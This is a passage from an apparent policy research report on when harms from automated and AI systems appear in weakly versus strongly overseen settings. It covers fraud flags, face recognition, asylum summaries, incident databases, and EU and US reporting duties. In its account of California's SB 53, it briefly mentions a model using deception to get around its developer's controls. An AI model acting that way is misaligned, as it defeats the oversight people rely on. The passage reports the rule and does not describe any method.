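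| Technology and failure | Weaker oversight: start of use; earliest documented harm | Stronger oversight: start of use; earliest documented harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flags that cut off honest people's money | Michigan: October 2013; late 2013 | US bank: 2011 or earlier; 2011 or earlier | Opposes the claim |
| Voice matching that confuses two people | UK visas: 2014; 2014 | UK banks: 2013; none found | Leans towards the claim |
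| Face recognition that picks the wrong person | US police: 2001; February 2019 | Photo tagging: 2010; none found | Cannot be dated |
| Language-model summaries with false statements | UK asylum: May 2024; unknown | UK medicine: 2025 or earlier; 2025 | Cannot be dated |

**Fraud flags.** Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag suspicious deposits for staff to review. From at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically responded by freezing all of the customer's accounts, not just the suspect deposit. The freezes affected more than a million customers, who went without their money for at least two weeks on average. Some had presumably deposited bad cheques, so the million is not a count of false positives. These findings come from the *Consent Order* (2022) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, a settlement in which the bank neither admitted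 nor denied them. The CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" but did not say whether the filter used machine learning.

These freezes score about 8 on the accountability table. Customers notice a freeze at once (2) but can contest it only after losing access (1). They can complain to the regulator for free (2). Regulators can inspect the bank (1) and receive confidential reports (1), and the bank sometimes pays for its errors (1).

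Bank customers therefore suffered this failure at least two years before Michigan's benefit claimants did. But the order might reverse if the search went back to 1977, when US officials began matching welfare rolls against government payrolls by computer.

The harm to welfare claimants was also worse than the harm to bank customers. Michigan demanded four times the disputed sum and seized wages. Wells Fargo returned customers' money when it closed their accounts, and agreed to pay over $160 million in remediation, roughly $160 per customer. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation on top of the backdated payments, or about 23p for each eligible claimant whose Child Benefit it had stopped.

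**Voice matching.** In 2014, the British government was cancelling students' visas based on voice matches. We found no report of a bank customer losing money to a false match, only a 2017 press test of HSBC's system. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* describes how the reporter's non-identical twin got into his account by imitating his voice. According to Finextra's *Twins fool HSBC voice biometrics*, the system let callers check a balance and move money between linked accounts, but not pay anyone else. HSBC said that voice checks had significantly reduced fraud.

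Barclays introduced voice checks for wealthy clients in 2013, so a bank could have suffered an unreported loss before the visa cases. But the loss would have had to happen within about a year, while few customers were using the system, so this pair somewhat supports the claim.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face recognition match, and the case became public that June. It was then the earliest known arrest of this kind in the United States. Within weeks, the press reported that Detroit police had also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver after a false match, in July 2019. Reporters later revealed that in February 2019, police in New Jersey had arrested Nijeer Parks after a false match. An investigator who ran the test in the summer of 2020 would therefore have used too late a date for the first such arrest.

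Wrongful arrests continued after these stories, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen by June 2026. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reported that a woman who spent six months in jail alleges North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue over his 2024 arrest, holding that police cannot arrest someone on an uncorroborated match (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Nobody knows how many searches police ran in those years, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

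Errors in consumer face recognition are hard to date because a wrong name on a holiday photo does so little damage that nobody records it. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Facebook suggested names for faces from 2010 and shut the feature down in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. But that case was about collecting face data without proper consent, not misidentifying people.

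Retail settings make the comparison even harder. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, and that staff had followed or accused customers whom the software wrongly matched to suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system. The system would score low on accountability even though it scanned ordinary consumers, so an investigator who treated all retail use as well overseen would misclassify the case.

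**Summaries.** No one has established when a faulty AI summary first harmed an asylum applicant. In medicine, a London patient was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 after an AI-written summary of his records wrongly listed diabetes. The harm was small, and it came to light because he knew he was not diabetic. Asylum applicants never see the summaries, so harm may have been documented first in medicine only because patients are better placed to notice it.

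### Failures that surfaced elsewhere first

Chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, came to public attention through consumers. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a companion chatbot for weeks. In the United States, a 14-year-old boy died in 2024 after months of conversation with another chatbot. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the case mainly to a design that encouraged dependence on a humanlike character. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but six of the 12 were safety tests or composite reports rather than individual cases.

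These products would get a middling accountability score because users know they are talking to a machine and bereaved families can sue, but outsiders can rarely inspect the conversations. The deaths are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that harm appears first in welfare, borders and prisons than against the idea that weak oversight matters.

Invented legal citations are a clearer counterexample. On March 1, 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases made up by ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. In litigation, each side faces a paid opponent who has a reason to look up every source. An asylum applicant may have no lawyer to check whether an official note used against them exists. The British refusal that relied on a nonexistent note came to light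 in July 2026, more than three years after the Avianca brief. If AI did invent the note, the failure appeared first in the setting with stronger oversight, and that warning went unused.

The law requires driverless car companies to report crashes. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The public knew of the crash almost at once. About three weeks later, California regulators suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. A company may still hide part of what happened, but it can hardly hide that someone was hurt. There is no obvious low-accountability setting to pair with robot taxis, so the case can't count in the paired test and is evidence only about concealment.

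### Are children the earliest indicator?

In the working paper *Children as Canaries*, Gilly (2025) makes the rival claim that children show AI harms before adults do because they must attend the schools that use these systems, are easier to influence, and generate large amounts of data. The paper gives dated comparisons in three areas, but none passes the paired-date test.

Gilly notes that a school district in Lockport, New York, switched on its face recognition system in May 2019, eight months before the Williams arrest. This compares the first use on children with the first harm to an adult. Police had been using the technology since 2001, and the Parks arrest came three months before the date given for Lockport.

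For predictive scores, the test compares Allegheny County's child abuse tool, which began in 2016, with COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. COMPAS became notorious in 2016, but courts had already been using it for years. Because the Allegheny tool scores families, parents bear much of the harm when it is wrong.

The evidence on recommendation systems is more substantial but lacks comparable data on adults. An internal Facebook presentation from March 2020 reported that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse, but there is no matching figure for women. Gilly calls adults' experiences of polarisation and radicalisation on these platforms "contemporaneous".

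The claim's wording is also a problem. Gilly proposes that harm to children comes before *recognition* of the same harm in adults, which can be true even when adults are hurt first. If a product hurts adults in January and children in June, and the public learns about the harm to adults in December, the harm to children still comes six months before that recognition.

Gilly drew on 40 documents about children, which are unlikely to mention harms that reached adults first. The 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected also can't show whether harm reached children first, because all of them involve minors. In that collection, harm occurred more often alongside misuse and failures of governance or deployment than alongside faults in the model itself. In one case from 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed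 him before anyone had confirmed the alert.

Much of Gilly's explanation is about accountability, since a pupil who cannot opt out is in much the same position as a prisoner. To separate the effect of age from that of oversight, an investigator would need four groups: children and adults under good oversight, and children and adults under poor oversight. Gilly accepts that some harms, such as those from biased hiring software, reach adults first.

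### What chance and selection can do

If the order within each pair were random, at least 8 of 10 pairs would favour the claim 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses have at least eight heads (45 + 10 + 1). With only four pairs, all four would favour the claim by chance about 6% of the time, so the four pairs above are too few to establish it.

Ten pairs is also a small sample. If the low-accountability setting came first in 70% of all pairs, a random sample of ten would include eight or more such pairs only 38% of the time, so a failed test would be weak evidence against the claim. The pairs must also be independent, and ten pairs that all involve software from one supplier are closer to a single observation.

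Biased selection of cases can mislead more than chance. Suppose the true order is random, but a pair becomes notorious 40% of the time when a low-accountability setting came first and 10% of the time otherwise, perhaps because journalists like stories about ignored warnings. Then 80% of the notorious pairs will support the claim. A researcher who picks ten of them has a 68% chance of finding eight or more that support it, even though the claim is false.

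Uneven investigation has a similar effect. Australia held a Royal Commission into Robodebt, so investigators can date that failure closely and trace it back to internal advice. Few private companies have faced a comparable inquiry, so their earliest harms will look more recent than they were.

### Comparing detection lags

| Case | First harm | Outside knowledge | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
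| Invented citations, New York | March 2023 | March 2023 | 2 weeks |
| Child Benefit checks, 2025 rollout | August 2025 | October 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Late 2013 | April 2015 | About 18 months |
| Child Benefit checks, from the pilot | March 2024 at the earliest | October 2025 | Up to 19 months |
| Robodebt | 2015 | December 2016 | 1 to 2 years |
| Wells Fargo account freezes | 2011 or earlier | August 2017 | At least 5½ years |

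Measured from its pilot, HMRC's wrongful stopping of payments took about as long to attract outside scrutiny as Robodebt did. Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, and took up to two years to attract such scrutiny. HMRC had been stopping eligible families' payments since its own pilot in 2024. The lag looks much shorter when measured from HMRC's 2025 rollout. *Calls for inquiry*, from The Detail, which broke the story with the Guardian, reports that it emerged within weeks of the rollout that HMRC had wrongly flagged thousands of parents.

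The difference is largely due to volume. If each harmed person has a small chance *p* of bringing the failure to public attention, the chance that it stays hidden after *n* people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 1 in 2,000, the failure would have a 49% chance of staying hidden after the 1,411 eligible claimants whom HMRC suspended in the pilot, and a chance below 0.1% after 14,000. Robodebt also became a scandal only once the department was sending thousands of letters a week. The press can therefore report a large failure quickly and miss a small one for years, even when both are equally likely to harm each person they affect.

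Outsiders may also know only part of what is wrong. By the end of 2016, less than two years after the pilot, Australians knew that Robodebt's debts were often wrong, and some suspected that averaging was unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The government's top legal adviser did not conclude that averaging was unlawful until September 2019, more than four years after the pilot.

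The bank has the longest lag in the table and far more oversight than any of the welfare agencies. Fortune (2017) reported in August that the regulator was examining the freezes, and Wells Fargo described the matter as "newer to the public". Oman Observer's *Wells Fargo troubles shift to real bank accounts* (2017) describes several earlier complaints in the regulator's database from customers who had suffered hardship after the bank froze or closed their accounts, but the wider public had not seen the pattern. The bank had also changed its practice ten months before the public heard of it.

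Companies in general seldom volunteer such information. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' securities filings, and the companies had reported 33 of them in those filings.

### Working out the usable lead time

The usable lead time equals the gap between the first harms in the two settings, minus the detection lag in the earlier one.

In a hypothetical case, software harms benefit claimants at the start of 2015, the public finds out at the start of 2019, and similar software harms hospital patients at the start of 2018. The gap between the two harms is three years and the lag before disclosure is four, so the lead time is minus one year. If disclosure had taken six months, the lead time would have been plus two and a half years. Every month that monitoring removes from the lag adds a month of lead time, but no improvement in monitoring would help if the second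 harm followed the first within days.

Real dates can produce equally discouraging results. Michigan's system sometimes averaged earnings, and did so before Robodebt. The first harm in Michigan occurred roughly 15 months before the Australian pilot began but took about 18 months to detect, so the lead time was around minus three months. Both were welfare systems, so the calculation also can't show whether the wider public would get a warning.

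A positive lead time does not guarantee that the later harm will be prevented. The public learned of Wells Fargo's account freezes more than six years before HMRC began suspending Child Benefit on the basis of travel data. By then the bank had moved to holding only the suspect deposit where that was enough. HMRC still stopped payments before asking questions, and changed this practice only in 2026.

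### The result for each part of the claim

*Earlier use* holds for only some technologies. Police had face recognition nine years before Facebook offered it to the public, but language models reached consumers well before asylum offices. Mackler may be right that surveillance databases were used on noncitizens first, but she doesn't give the dates of first use for both noncitizens and others that would extend the point to AI in general.

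The evidence for *greater harm per use* is better, at least on severity. After false matches, Parks spent ten days in jail and students lost their courses, while the BBC reporter lost nothing. Wrongly flagged claimants in Michigan faced penalties that bank customers did not. It is unknown whether errors are also more frequent in these settings, because almost no deployer publishes both the number of decisions and the number of mistakes.

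The *longer concealment* claim does not hold in general. A regulated bank's failure stayed out of public view for longer than any of the welfare failures in the table, and HMRC's mass suspensions surfaced within weeks. How long a failure stays hidden seems to depend on whether anyone outside the deployer can see the error and has a reason to pursue it. Parents can see a missing payment and opposing lawyers can look up a citation, but asylum applicants cannot see a summary and prisoners cannot check the data behind a score. The claim is therefore most plausible for systems whose errors are hidden from the people they affect, but the date of first harm is usually missing for those systems.

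None of the four pairs shows *transfer*, where a failure begins in a low-accountability setting, becomes public there, and later recurs for the same cause in a well-overseen one. If anything, the account freezes and the invented citations suggest movement in the opposite direction. Transfer is unproven but not refuted, since it could easily be absent from four hand-picked pairs even if it happens elsewhere.

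## What existing incident records leave out

The four pairs were not a fair sample because each began with a well-known failure. Drawing cases from a public database of AI incidents would have a similar problem, because most entries also begin as news stories. The databases therefore leave out many failures that the press didn't report.

### How the two main databases collect incidents

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which of these describe a distinct incident. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Some volunteers set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press, but most send in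 articles they happen to read. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a little over a hundred people read.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of related articles from a commercial news platform, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Some of those entries are duplicates. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so two articles about the same event that appear a week apart can become two incidents. It also picks up general stories about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the general stories and duplicates.

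One entry can also cover harm to many people. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting a continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident. Counted this way, Robodebt's unlawful debts against some 433,000 people equal a single wrongful arrest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count harm spread across many people as an unsettled question. The choice of method has a large effect on records of welfare failures, because one rule or model may process every claim in a country.

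### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. Suppose Asylum Text Analytics flags a woman's US asylum application because her statement resembles several others, but they are similar only because one legal charity wrote them all from a template. The officer handling her case becomes suspicious and wrongly rejects her claim.

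- Detection: someone must be able to see the harm. She knows she lost, but an outsider cannot easily tell that the rejection was wrong.
- Attribution: someone must recognise that AI contributed. The agency does not tell her about the flag, so she and her lawyer blame the officer.
- Recording: someone must create a record, and the record must survive. If she later wins in immigration court, the judge will probably write about her credibility and not about software.
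- Disclosure: the record must reach someone who reports it. US asylum records are generally confidential, and she may not want the people she fled to read about her.
- Capture: the database must pick up the report. The OECD's news platform may not cover a law clinic's newsletter, and the AI Incident Database will include the story only if someone submits it.
- Scope: the event must fit the database's definition. Hers should, because the tool uses machine learning and the OECD counts indirect harm and violations of human rights.

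A Michigan benefit claimant's case could have passed the first five filters and failed the sixth, because MiDAS applied fixed rules. The cases of parents whose payments HMRC suspended could pass the early filters more easily, because the parents noticed the missing money, had a letter asking about their travel, and could call a journalist without putting themselves in danger.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic events that affect well-resourced English speakers, such as a US chatbot producing a shocking reply that goes viral. They think bias cases that reach court are somewhat less likely to appear, and slow harms to poor or remote groups are the least likely. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise certain postcodes, and the lender might replace it before anyone identifies the pattern. The ranking is based on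 reasoning, and the researchers did not measure how many harms pass each filter.

### How the filters distort a count

The table shows how many of 10,000 harms remain after each filter in each of two invented settings. Every harm fits the database's definition, so the scope filter removes none. Each rate is the share of the remaining harms that pass that filter.

| Filter | Weak oversight: pass rate | Harms left | Strong oversight: pass rate | Harms left |
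|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 8,100 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 7,290 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 200 | 0.8 | 5,832 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 5,249 |

The database records 1% of harms in the first setting and about 52% in the second. The 1% is the product of several rates, none of them extraordinarily low. If the database held 100 incidents from each setting, they would represent 10,000 harms in the first and about 190 in the second, more than a fiftyfold difference.

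Improving the database itself would not help much. If it captured every available report from the first setting, it would still record only 2% of harms. Perfect disclosure alone would raise the share to 5%, the most any single improvement could achieve. Even if every later filter were perfect, the database could not record more than 20% of harms without better detection or attribution, both of which happen long before a database editor sees anything.

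### What studies of the records have found

Measuring the pass rates requires an independent count of the harms, which rarely exists. The available studies instead document parts of the skew.

Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and 141 from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. Jiao and colleagues caution that this reflects what reaches the public, because a child's growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and rarely produces a single event to report. Their codebook also included marginalisation and stigmatisation of an individual child, but no incident received either code. Both surely happen to children, although some cases may have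 been coded as other harms because each incident could have only one code for harm to an individual.

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. In half of the 1,901 incidents they matched to US securities filings, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies tend to disclose a harm when it could cost them money.

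The comparison of developers and deployers is more relevant to welfare offices and prisons. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied, but for 24% of incidents in which they had only used someone else's system. Government agencies generally don't file such reports. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator.

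Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, the study included only incidents already in a public database, so these percentages don't measure how many harms are missing from such databases.

Even technology companies with extensive logs depend on people to notice some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A customer whose software stops working will call the supplier, but asylum applicants can't report errors in interview summaries they never see.

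Definitions can also exclude hidden harm. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as, among other things, an event that "becomes public", so a failure that a deployer conceals does not count as one.

### Missing dates, causes and settings

Many incidents that do enter a database lack the information needed for the paired-date test. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database, which is usually later. An investigator who treated the two dates as equivalent would make hidden failures seem more recent than they were.

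The recorded causes are also uncertain. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently chose the main failure behind each incident. In a random sample of 150, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The conventional threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8. Evidence of transfer requires showing that two failures have the same cause, so an investigator would usually need to check the court file or audit behind an entry.

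Allmendinger and colleagues' codes do not include the setting either. They label the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which organisations were responsible. A count of welfare, border and prison incidents would therefore need a new search, which could use these terms:

- Welfare: "welfare", "unemployment", "social security", "childcare benefit", "benefit fraud"
- Borders: "asylum", "immigration", "visa", "border", "deportation"
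- Prisons: "prison", "inmate", "parole", "probation", "recidivism"

The search terms will produce many false matches. A search for "prison", for example, will return cases of people jailed for making deepfakes. Two people should read every result and record the reason for each exclusion. The AI Incident Database is the easier place to start because the OECD monitor's website allows only 100 results per download. The published count should include the search terms, the search date and the number of people each incident affected, so that Robodebt does not look equivalent to one wrongful arrest.

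For searches like this, Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. One example is "Among asylum applicants whose interviews a language model summarised, how many did officials wrongly refuse in 2026 because of an error in the summary?" They also keep partial matches, such as a faulty summary with no known refusal. If a search finds many partial matches and hardly any full ones, the question may be too narrow.

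### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

A legal duty to report can reveal failures without relying on journalists or volunteers. The European Commission (2025) listed early detection of risks in its notice *AI Act* as one aim of the reporting duty in Article 73 of that law.

The duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put their own names on them. A provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a limit of 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread breach of EU law or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer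 that finds a serious incident to immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. An agency that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition doesn't cover near misses. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

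Suppose a fraud model in an EU country wrongly stops a family's benefits for two months without harming anyone's health. The lost money may not count as serious harm to property, so the agency might have to report the mistake only if it breached a fundamental-rights obligation. The Dutch childcare benefits model might well have met that test, since the data protection authority found the model's use of citizenship discriminatory. A random error that affected all nationalities equally would be harder to classify.

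The deadline also starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. The Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after launch but does not specify how they should analyse the data, so a provider could meet every deadline and still miss most errors.

Outsiders may not see the incident reports that providers file, because the reports go to national authorities, which have no duty to publish them. For breaches of fundamental rights, the authorities must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality regulators. Those bodies could notice a pattern that individual applicants cannot.

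### When the EU duty starts

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on other rules that define which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The list includes policing and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, migration and access to essential services. The reporting duty will probably have little effect in these areas before that date.

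| Type of system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for benefits, migration or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or after a significant redesign if that comes first |
| AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

A benefits agency that launches a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to report a serious incident. The delay also gives agencies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

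Police forces have a further exemption. When they use a system that someone else supplied, their duty to report incidents does not cover sensitive operational data. If that data would show why the system picked the wrong person, the provider may learn that something went wrong but not why. The exemption mentions law enforcement authorities but not asylum offices.

The Act does not bind the British agencies in the earlier cases. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required AI incident reporting.

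### California and New York

The American laws cover much less. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
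- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's law uses the same definition of an incident. Neither state requires developers to make the incidents public.

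These laws go further than the EU's in one respect, because they count deception by a model even if it has not yet harmed anyone. But they would not cover a false flag on an asylum application or a mistaken parole score. Even if a frontier model wrote a faulty interview summary that led to a wrongful refusal, the mistake would not fit any of the four categories, and the agency using the model would have no duty to report it.

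### What press-based databases can do

Press-based databases have some advantages over official reports. Volunteers and software can run them at low cost, they cover almost any kind of AI and harm, and they don't need a deployer's permission. They can also include incidents that no law requires anyone to report. Specialist sources, such as crash reports for driverless cars, are usually more representative but exist for only a few kinds of harm.

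A database also gives a minimum. If it contains 50 genuine cases, at least 50 occurred. Mengesha and colleagues accept that duplicates inflate the totals, but argue that underreporting is severe enough for the count to remain a reasonable lower bound for most harms. The argument is sound for a large total but less safe for a narrow search. Only three individual cases remained after the 77 matches on self-harm were cleaned, so treating 77 as a minimum would have been badly wrong. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harm and near harm, so a researcher should remove unconfirmed cases and near misses before treating its count as a minimum.

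Even a sound minimum may be too low to be informative. In the weak-oversight example above, "at least 100" would be true even though the real number was 10,000. The individual entries are often more useful than the total, because they can show how a failure happens and where else to look. An investigator who reads about a data-matching method that mistook one person for another can ask other agencies, including those with no recorded incidents, whether they use the same method.

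## Listing deployments and drawing a sample

A monitor that doesn't want to rely on journalists has to examine deployments that nobody has complained about. It needs a list of deployments, which statisticians call a sampling frame, and a way of choosing from the list that doesn't favor notorious systems. Before making the list, it has to decide what to count, because that determines what goes on it.

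### Writing the monitoring question

The monitoring question that Mengesha and colleagues recommend follows a template: among *S* (subject) that *O* (opportunity for harm), how many *R* (risk event) per *T* (timeframe)? For the UK's asylum summaries, the question might be:

*Among interview summaries that the Home Office gave to asylum decision-makers, how many per quarter misstated or left out a fact that mattered to the claim?*

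To answer this question, the monitor counts faulty summaries, some of which will harm nobody. Counting wrongful refusals would measure the harm more directly, but a checker would have to show that the official relied on the mistake and would otherwise have granted asylum. Comparing a summary with its transcript takes little more than an hour. The monitor can then look into refusals only in the cases with faulty summaries.

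The monitor needs to write down rules for interpreting the wording before anyone reads a summary. "Gave to asylum decision-makers" excludes summaries that specialists removed first, as they did in the pilot. "A fact that mattered" could mean any fact that the refusal letter relies on, or any fact that could affect the outcome. The monitor will find more faults under the second definition, so changing definitions between quarters could lead it to report a deterioration that never happened.

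The answer also needs a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence on harm and on exposure in four tiers. In the first and best tier, the analyst reads the figure from an authoritative source. In the second, the analyst combines partial sources, and in the third, asks experts for a plausible range. In the fourth, the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst should give no estimate. The weaker of the two grades applies to the whole answer. Outsiders can only infer the number of asylum summaries from the Home Office's caseload, so even a perfect count of faulty summaries would leave the rate in the second tier.

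A monitor covering many systems needs a broader question, such as "Among government AI deployments that affected individuals in 2027, how many made serious errors in at least 5% of cases?" An outsider can start to build the list of deployments needed to answer this question, whereas only the Home Office has the list of summaries needed to answer the first one.

### Where to find deployments

Each line of the list should describe one system used by one deployer during a stated period, the same unit as in the accountability score. Two agencies that use the same face-matching app get separate lines. Each line should also give the supplier, the mechanism, the start of use, the number of decisions and the source of each fact, with missing facts marked "unknown".

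| Source | What it can add | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public registers | Names, purposes, start dates | Late, withheld or loosely described uses |
| Procurement records | Suppliers, contract dates, maximum volumes | Tools built in-house, free trials |
| Impact assessments | Data used, purpose, an early date | Systems launched without one |
| Information requests | Internal lists, test results | Whatever the agency can exempt |
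| Court files | How a system worked in a disputed case | Systems nobody has sued over |

Contracts may not show which AI tools they support. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office's two asylum tools run on an OpenAI model accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Someone searching contracts for "asylum" might find only a general agreement for cloud computing.

Contracts can also set an upper limit on exposure. Mackler reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired 13 companies to locate people using commercial data and AI-assisted research, and that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. The maximum is 650,000 a month, though the real number could be far lower.

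Court files mostly turn up systems that have already caused trouble. Those systems belong on the list, but they should have the same chance of being sampled as similar systems that nobody has sued over.

### The US inventories

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. The latest instructions from the White House budget office (OMB), *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), required agencies to publish their lists by January 28, 2026. Agencies must include pilots, systems still in development, and purchased tools. They give the date each use began and, for uses they classify as "high-impact", state whether people can appeal. A monitor can take a start date and part of an accountability score directly from these entries.

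The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems. Agencies can also withhold entries from the public on the grounds that apply to freedom-of-information requests, but not to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. The Department of Justice, which runs federal prisons, left some information out of its *AI Inventory* (2025) as sensitive to law enforcement. The rules do not cover state systems, so neither Michigan's fraud system nor Louisiana's parole score would appear in the inventories.

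A less obvious gap is that agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, without an entry for each tool. Those uses include summarising virtual interviews and searching for agency information, so they might cover American versions of the two British asylum tools. An agency would have to list such tools individually only if it judged them to be high-impact.

Agencies have a lot of discretion in that judgement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 205 active uses in January 2026. DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not. The other 46 were in categories that the rules presume to be high-impact, but DHS decided that they were not. One of the 46 was a Palantir tool called ELITE, which helps ICE find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that ELITE only supplies addresses and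 is not the principal basis for any decision. That may be a fair reading of the rule, but a wrong address can send agents to the wrong home, so a monitor should start from all 97 uses that were either classed as high-impact or presumed to be.

Entries also change. In July 2026 DHS published a revised inventory, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared with the January version. The new version showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed the tool as in development. ICE moved a licence-plate reader from full use back to pilot status and deleted information about its safeguards. DHS removed another entry without giving a reason.

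The same update helps establish when ICE used Hurricane Score, its estimate of whether someone would abscond. ICE first used it in February 2019 and retired it between the two versions. Agencies must list a retired system in the next annual inventory but can drop it after that. A monitor should therefore save a dated copy of every version, since the current list will eventually omit a system that ran for seven years.

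### How many tools are missing

Comparing a public list with an internal one gives a rough idea of what the public list leaves out. Mackler counted 23 ICE tools in the public inventory, and the litigation records for May 2024 included roughly 42. If all 23 were among those 42, the public inventory covered about 55% of the tools in the records.

However, Mackler may have compared an internal list from May with a public list from seven months later. Immigration Impact also counts 23 ICE uses, but in the 2024 inventory, which DHS published that December. Some tools could have been retired in between, and DHS merged some entries that year. But the public list available in May could also have been shorter than 23, because the 2023 inventory had only 39 entries for all the immigration agencies together. Explaining the gap would require matching the two lists tool by tool.

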